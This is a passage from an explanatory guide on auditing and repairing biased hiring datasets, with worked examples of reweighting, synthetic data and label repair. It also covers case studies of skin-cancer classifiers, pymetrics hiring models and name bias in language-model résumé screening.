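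Raking needs only the total for each characteristic, so it can be used when nobody has published figures for the combinations. However, it does not guarantee that the combinations are right. After the steps above, older women make up 11.5% of the weighted file but should make up 14%. The employer's second invented file has the right totals for sex and age but only 100 older women, and raking on those totals would change nothing.

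The employer could instead weight each combination directly. Each of the 100 older women would then count 14 times, as would any error in her label, and the effective sample size would fall from 10,000 to about 3,500. Very large weights are therefore a sign that the file has too few records of some group, and weighting cannot help if it has none. *A Bayesian Hierarchical Hurdle Beta-Binomial Model for Survey-Weighted Bounded Counts* (2026) describes a more extreme case, an American survey of 6,785 childcare centres with weights from 1 to 462 and an effective sample size of about 1,800.

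Analysts sometimes merge small categories or cap the largest weights. According to Battaglia and colleagues, capping usually makes estimates more stable but can bring back some bias. If the employer capped the weights at 5, older women would make up only 5.5% of the weighted file.

In weighting, the choice of characteristics matters more than the choice of method. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, tested weighting methods on more than 30,000 interviews with members of online panels and checked the results against reliable answers from federal surveys on 24 questions. The best method reduced the average error from 8.4 percentage points to 6. Adding political characteristics to the usual demographic ones reduced the error by 1.4 points, while replacing raking with more complex methods never reduced it by more than 0.3. Increasing the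 sample from 2,000 to 8,000 made almost no difference.

### Collecting more real records

Adding a few well-chosen records can work better than weighting existing ones heavily. If the employer added 300 older women to its second file, each older woman's record would need a weight of 3.6 instead of 14, and the effective sample size would roughly double, to 7,200. Adding 300 records in the file's existing proportions would raise it by only about 100. Independent assessors, not the managers, should label the new records.

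The burden of targeted collection falls mainly on the people who were left out of the data. Suppose a group makes up 1% of 100,000 potential applicants and the employer wants 385 records from that group and 385 from everyone else. It would need data from 39% of the group but only 0.4% of the others. Members of a small group are also easier to identify. If only 12 older women have applied for technical posts, a colleague might recognise one of them from her age and job history even without her name.

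Consent is difficult too, because someone who wants a job may not feel free to refuse the employer's request. Reusing old records avoids a new request, but the people in them may have agreed only to an assessment for one vacancy. Article 10, as given in AESIA's guide, requires providers to consider why personal data was originally collected. AESIA also recommends consulting affected groups directly, and warns that one member, such as a colleague on the design team, cannot always speak for the rest.

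A reasonable approach is to work out the smallest number of records needed to answer the question, pay people for their time, and keep the request separate from any job application. If too few people agree, the employer can exclude the group's members from automated ranking and have trained assessors review their applications. This protects people's privacy, but the employer must then make sure these applicants are not at a disadvantage.

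### Synthetic records

Synthetic records are cheaper than real ones and don't require anyone to supply more data. Some methods create a new record by blending two similar real ones, while others use a generative model. Both change the balance of the data, as reweighting does, and add any errors made in generating the records. Ma, Lyu and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?*, analyse these two effects for rare outcomes. They find that synthetic records can correct some ranking errors in a model that is too simple for its task, but otherwise can at most reduce the effect of chance in small samples.

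Synthetic records can still reduce bias more than reweighting does. In *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026) simulated two groups and compared how often a model correctly identified people in each group who had the outcome it was looking for. The gap between the groups was 28 percentage points with the original data, 24 after reweighting and 21 after adding blended synthetic records. It fell to 14 when they chose how many records to add to each group instead of making all the groups equal in size. In a related simulation, they cut one group from 3,000 real records to as few as 60, and the results became unstable when the group was smallest.

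For *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) generated 40,000 chest scans, divided equally by sex, age group and COVID-19 status. They scored classifiers on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Training data | Average score | Score for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real scans | 0.78 | 0.17 |
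| 40,000 real and 40,000 synthetic scans together | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| 40,000 synthetic scans first, then 585 real ones | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Mixing the synthetic scans with only 500 real ones made the classifier worse, so the order of training mattered as well as the data. The generator had learned from 62,829 other real scans, so the last row is not evidence that 585 real scans are enough. Another model identified the intended age group in only about a third of the synthetic scans, compared with a fifth by guessing, which leaves some doubt about how well they represent older and younger patients.

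An employer with one flawed file has no such reserve of good data. Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, gave four language models up to 80 example records and had them write thousands more. Groups that appeared more often in the examples also appeared more often in the output. When the researchers asked for equal numbers of men and women, the models still copied the link between sex and income in the examples, and did so more closely when given more examples. If the employer asked such a model for more women's applications, the generated applications would probably have an invitation rate close to 21%.

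Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, compared a million artificial Korean profiles with the official population register. Every group defined by sex, age and province was within 1.81 percentage points of its true share. They point out that even with this close match, the profiles could give unrealistic answers to survey questions, because the profiles within each group might differ from real people.

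Removing bias from synthetic data can also hide it. *FairDiffuseVQVAE* (2026) warns that a model trained on such data may appear fair while operating in a biased world. It also cites research in which bias grew as each generation of models learned from the output of the last. The employer should therefore use real records to test any tool trained on synthetic ones. Ibrahim and colleagues found that synthetic test scans ranked groups in the same order as a large real test set, but they recommend using synthetic scans only to find out which groups fare worst, not to measure how badly.

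### Repairing the labels

If an audit with blind re-rating shows that the labels are biased, the employer can extend the re-rating to all 7,528 rejected applications. This would take about 2,500 hours with two raters spending ten minutes each per application. Alternatively, the employer can save that time by training on the 1,000 applications already re-rated in the audit, weighted to reflect the whole file. Their effective sample size is about 925, which may be enough for a simple model, but the employer would then need other applications to test it.

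The audit estimated that 11.5% of the rejected women were qualified, but the employer should not correct the labels by picking 345 of these women at random and marking them "qualified". Although the total would match the estimate, about 305 of the 345 would be unqualified, and a model would learn from those errors.

When a label measures the wrong thing, the developer needs a different label, because re-rating the same one more carefully does not help. The makers of the American health algorithm, for example, replaced cost alone with a combination of cost and health.

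### Deleting the sensitive column

Deleting the column for sex, a tempting repair because it is quick and seems impartial, leaves proxy variables in place. Ionescu and colleagues cite research on mortgage lending in which automated systems that supposedly ignored race still approved fewer minority applicants.

A gap can arise even without a proxy for prejudice. In simulations by Ma, Zhang and Zhang, the model had no information about group membership. It fitted one rule to everyone, and that rule suited the group that supplied most of the positive examples.

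Without the sex column, the employer also could not calculate that managers invited 27% of men and 21% of women, reweight the file, or check whether a repair had worked. It is better to leave sex out of the model's inputs and store it in a separate file that only the people testing for bias can open. For ethnicity and other special categories of data, EU law requires stricter safeguards and eventual deletion, so the employer should finish its tests and record the results before deleting the data.

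### Making the decision

The employer can accept the dataset, accept it for a narrower use, repair and retest it, or refuse it. It should accept the dataset for its original purpose only if the dataset passes every test at the margins the employer set in advance, which this one does not.

A dataset that is unsuitable for one purpose can still suit a narrower one. *Auditing the quality of datasets used in algorithmic decision-making systems* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2022) gives the example of a dataset containing only women, which could suit a tool for cervical cancer but not one that allocates hospital beds.

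Hidden selection may also require a narrower claim about whom the dataset represents. In the employer's matched file, 30% of people were qualified, compared with 25% of potential applicants. If a random sample revealed this difference, the employer could give each qualified person a weight of 0.83 and everyone else 1.07. Those weights would be enough if qualification alone had affected who applied. If other, unrecorded differences remained, the employer could limit the tool to applicants recruited in the same way as those in the file.

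After a repair, the employer should test the tool on new applications that independent raters have assessed. Repeating the original test on the reweighted file would prove nothing, because the reweighting sets the share of women to exactly 46%. If the tool does in fact select 90% of qualified people of each sex, the employer would need about 620 qualified women and 620 qualified men for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is under five points. Finding that many would take roughly 2,100 applications from each sex.

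If it cannot afford the repair or the test, it should refuse the file for ranking applicants.

A written decision lets others check the reasoning and keeps them from treating a limited approval as a general one. After a successful repair, the employer's decision might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Version 2, with 10,000 applications and new labels |
| Permitted use | Ranking applicants for office posts in one country |
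| Excluded use | Technical posts, because too few older women applied for them |
| Tests | Every result with its margin and date, including the original failures |
| Repairs | Weights of 1.21 and 0.87; two raters reassessed all rejected applications |
| Remaining doubts | People who never heard of the jobs may differ from those who applied |
| Responsibility | The manager who approved the use, and any objections from colleagues |
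| Expiry | 31 December 2028, or earlier if conditions change |

A dataset needs an expiry date because it can become unrepresentative as the population changes. The gap between the Korean profiles and the official register was smallest in January 2025, but by April 2026 the population in the register had shifted by more than twice that gap. Song and Hong therefore advise users to repeat the comparison with current figures.

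Some events should reopen the decision before it expires. AESIA mentions a new location, new users, new data sources, unplanned new uses and changes in social norms. If the employer stopped treating career breaks as a weakness, for example, it would have to review any labels from raters who had marked people down for them. The employer could also add a numerical trigger, such as women's share of new applications falling outside 43% to 49%.

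## Whether a dataset that passes produces fair results

Suppose the invented employer has repaired its file of 10,000 applications. Women now make up 46% of the applicants, independent assessors have corrected every label, and 30% of each sex are qualified. A tool trained on this file could still overlook many more qualified women than qualified men, because the developer also chooses which columns the model uses, what it optimises and how to turn its scores into decisions.

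### Data or design

People who regard bias as mainly a data problem can point out that an untrained model contains no information about women or career breaks, so whatever it learns about them comes from its examples. A model trained on the employer's original file would score qualified women below qualified men only because managers had invited fewer of them. In the study of the American health algorithm, changing only the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. Correcting a dataset also helps every model later trained on it.

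In a 2021 essay, *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued that bias can come from the model as well as the data. Training a model for a shorter or longer time, or compressing it to save computing power, can add errors on rare cases while barely changing average accuracy. Hooker also argued that changing the model can be easier than collecting complete data. A 2022 report by NIST attributes bias to institutions' practices and the judgement of the people who build and use a system, as well as to data and algorithms.

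A design choice can create a gap even with the repaired file. Suppose the developer builds a simple model that uses only one column, which records whether an applicant has been continuously employed.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 5,400 | 4,600 |
| Qualified | 1,620 | 1,380 |
| Qualified, with unbroken employment | 1,458 (90%) | 828 (60%) |
| Not qualified, with unbroken employment | 756 (20%) | 644 (20%) |

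Among people with unbroken employment, 62% are qualified, compared with 11% of everyone else. The model therefore makes the fewest errors by selecting everyone with unbroken employment and no one else. This rule excludes 10% of the qualified men and 40% of the qualified women, even though the dataset has the right share of women and every label is correct.

One could still blame the data, on the grounds that the employment column is a poor measure of women's ability, or blame the design, on the grounds that the developer chose to rely on that column. The employer doesn't need to settle this. Either way, comparing the dataset with a labour survey or checking its labels would not reveal the fault.

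How the employer uses the scores is more clearly a design choice. With the managers' original labels, the same model could remove the bias or make it worse, depending on whether the employer invited everyone above a fixed score or a fixed number of people.

### Skin-cancer images from another country

Morales-Forero and colleagues tested whether image classifiers trained on data from one population work equally well for different groups in another. They trained five classifiers to distinguish malignant from benign skin lesions using HAM10000, a public set of 10,015 images from Australia and Austria. HAM10000 does not record skin tone, but earlier work put the share of darker skin at about 5%, roughly the share the researchers cite for the source population. Because the training data were roughly proportional to that population rather than balanced between groups, the study cannot show how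 classifiers trained on balanced data would have performed.

The researchers then tested the classifiers on 165 images from Bogotá, Colombia, 107 of lighter skin and 58 of darker skin. The published rates for ResNet-50, the most accurate of the five, imply these counts.

| ResNet-50 | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant lesions it identified | 70 of 79 (89%) | 15 of 19 (79%) |
| Benign lesions it identified | 20 of 28 (71%) | 23 of 39 (59%) |
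| Precision (share of its "malignant" verdicts that were right) | 70 of 78 (90%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |

All five classifiers had a precision gap of 40 to 46 percentage points. Much of this gap comes from the mix of test images, because 74% of the lighter-skin lesions were malignant but only 33% of the darker-skin ones. When malignant lesions are rarer, a larger share of the lesions that an equally good classifier labels malignant will be false alarms. If 74% of the darker-skin lesions had also been malignant and ResNet-50 had kept its detection rates, its precision for darker skin would have been 84%. The gaps in the first two rows are in the same direction, but chance could explain either of them (p = 0.095 and p = 0.104).

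Morales-Forero and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training images, because classifiers of five different designs all showed it. This is some evidence, but all five were tested on the same set of images, so the difference in malignancy within that set could also explain the pattern. Their results also varied widely. ResNet-50 recognised 59% of the benign lesions on darker skin, while VGG-16, trained on the same images, recognised none. To isolate the effect of the data, researchers would have to add real images of darker skin, retrain the same classifier and test it on the same patients.

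The study also proposes a measure called predictive representativity, which is a group's result minus the overall result. Experts set a tolerance for the difference, much like an acceptance margin for a dataset. ResNet-50's precision for darker skin was 0.30 below its overall precision. The measure has the same limitations as the result it compares. Precision, for example, also depends on how common malignant lesions are in each group.

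Testing on images held back from HAM10000 could not have revealed any of these gaps, because nobody had recorded skin tone. Camacho (2025), in *A Set of Rules for Model Validation*, similarly warns that if the training and test data lack the same kinds of case, the test makes a model look better than it will be in use.

### Hiring models built from current employees

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on hiring tools in actual use. It covers 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics.

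Applicants assessed by the vendor play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. The vendor builds a model for a position by having at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that position play the games. Their results are the positive examples, and results from random people in the vendor's database are the negative ones. A classifier learns to tell the two groups apart, then scores applicants by how closely their play resembles that of the staff. On average, the models did not recommend 42% of applicants, whom a human was then unlikely to consider further.

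This method could carry past hiring decisions into the model. If managers had turned away capable women, those women would be missing from the positive examples, and people like them could be among the negative ones. The vendor therefore tested each model before use on a separate set of past players, typically more than 10,000, with equal numbers from each protected group. Its stated procedure was to use only models that passed the four-fifths rule.

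Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe a summer 2020 audit of this procedure in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. The vendor paid for the audit through a grant to the auditors' university before it knew the results, and four of the vendor's employees co-wrote the article. The auditors read the code and confirmed that the models did not use race or sex as inputs. They also fed in deliberately skewed staff data and could not get a biased model past the check. They concluded that the vendor did what it claimed.

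The auditors had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of groups. They did not assess the vendor's later checks on models in use or whether the games predict job performance. They could not verify that the test group resembled real job seekers, because it contained only people who had applied to the vendor's earlier clients and volunteered their race and sex.

### Disparities hidden by the average

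Across all positions, the vendor's models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 0.90 times the highest, above the 0.8 threshold. Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, as US guidelines on employment discrimination require. They tested a group's results for a position only if at least 30 applicants from that group had reported their race, and counted a gap only if chance alone was unlikely to produce one that large, after allowing for the number of tests.

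| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to them | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most-recommended group | 11,513 | 29,320 |

In the affected positions, the shortfall for Black applicants averaged about 29 percentage points. An invented example with similar rates shows how a gap this large can disappear from the total.

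| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected positions | 175 of 500 (35%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.58 |
| Other positions | 870 of 1,500 (58%) | 870 of 1,500 (58%) | 1.00 |
| All positions | 1,045 of 2,000 (52%) | 1,170 of 2,000 (59%) | 0.89 |

Here the positions with equal rates dilute the gap. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out, as Stanford HAI's summary, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, explains. If a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, the average may look fair. In the paper, 26% of Black applicants' applications went to affected positions, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. The summary instead gives the 26% as a share of applicants.

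The results are less certain because about 60% of applicants did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect to have undercounted the affected positions, since many had too few applicants known to belong to a group to test. But if the applicants who reported their race differed from those who didn't, the gap in any one position could be larger or smaller than it appeared.

The vendor's test before use did not predict these results, and there are several possible reasons. Applicants for a finance job may differ from the vendor's pool of past players, and a model that barely passed with one group could fail with another. The vendor also adapted its tests for some clients. The study does not establish which explanation is right. The vendor's owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment, according to Lichtenberg.

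The study also does not show that the training data caused the disparities. It does not report the race of the employees whose games trained the models, so it cannot show whether models trained on mostly white staff had larger gaps. The games, the negative examples or the cut-off score could also have caused the disparities. The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, so they could not judge whether the scores were accurate. They also did not compare the tools with human recruiters at the same employers, so the study cannot show that such tools "increase racial bias", as Stanford HAI says.

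When employers use the same vendor, the same people can be rejected repeatedly. Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% every time. The average rejection rate was 42%, so if the decisions had been independent, only about 3% would have been rejected all four times. The vendor reuses an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one company. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models, at least 52 models recommended each person, so nobody was unsuitable for every position. An employer that tested only its own dataset could not discover that the people it rejected were also being rejected elsewhere.

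### Language models and identical résumés

In web text, European-American names are more strongly associated with pleasant words than African-American names are. Even so, most recent language models in one large experiment did not favour white applicants.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had 14 models decide whether to invite fictitious applicants to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The table shows four of the models.

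| Model | Release | Invitation rate for white names minus rate for Black names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 points (may be chance) |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023 and the only one that significantly favoured white names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

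Gao and colleagues suggest that later training, which developers add after a model has learned from text, first overcorrected the bias and then brought it closer to neutral. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) also suggests overcorrection, after finding that some models favoured Black and women candidates in occupations such as software engineering. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because successive models also differ in size and training text, and Gao and colleagues did not compare any model before and after its later training. Gadhia and colleagues found that OLMo 3's stories over-represented women even before later training, so a tilt towards women need not come from that training.

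The direction of bias also depends on what the model is deciding. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models rated women as more qualified than otherwise identical men and were up to three times as likely to hire them, yet recommended paying them less, in some models about 89 cents for every dollar paid to men.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found a smaller pay gap. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups, and kept the work history, education and skills the same. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men.

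These résumés differed in descriptive words as well as names, with words such as "decisive" in the men's versions and "empathetic" in the women's. In a follow-up with 300 résumés, the researchers gave both versions the same descriptions. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four when playing a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for about a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptive words accounted for the rest.

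Results also depend on the instructions and context a model is given. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic details about the job and company. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Removing a bias against names may leave other biases in place, such as the one Törnberg found against African American English.

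An audit of a corpus is therefore a poor predictor of how a finished model will treat applicants, but it can still show what to test. If the corpus contains hostile parodies of a dialect, for example, the developer should check how the model responds to covering letters in that dialect. When the developer keeps the corpus secret, tests of the model's decisions may be the only evidence an employer can get.

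### Tests of outcomes

After repairing its file, the employer still has to test the tool on newly assessed applications. In the example with the employment column, that test would show the 30-percentage-point gap.

The employer should also compare results for each post separately, though small numbers make this difficult. Suppose a tool selects half of each group in the long run, and 30 people from each group apply for a post. Chance alone would put a given group's selection rate below 80% of the other's about one time in five. The employer may have to combine several rounds of hiring for the same post to tell a real gap from chance. Combining different posts, however, could hide the gap.

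The employer can test what the tool reacts to by giving it pairs of applications that differ only in a name, a career break or writing style. The test should use the exact instructions and job details the tool will have in practice, and cover every output the employer intends to use, including any suggested salary. A tool that treats such pairs equally may still choose badly between candidates. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* found that many models scored below 0.95 on pairs in which one candidate was better qualified.

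Once the tool is in use, the employer should keep comparing its decisions on real applicants, including a random sample of those it rejects. Assessors can rate that sample independently. The employer should also repeat the earlier tests whenever the vendor updates the model or anyone changes the instructions or the cut-off score, because any of these changes can alter who gets an interview even if the training data stay the same.
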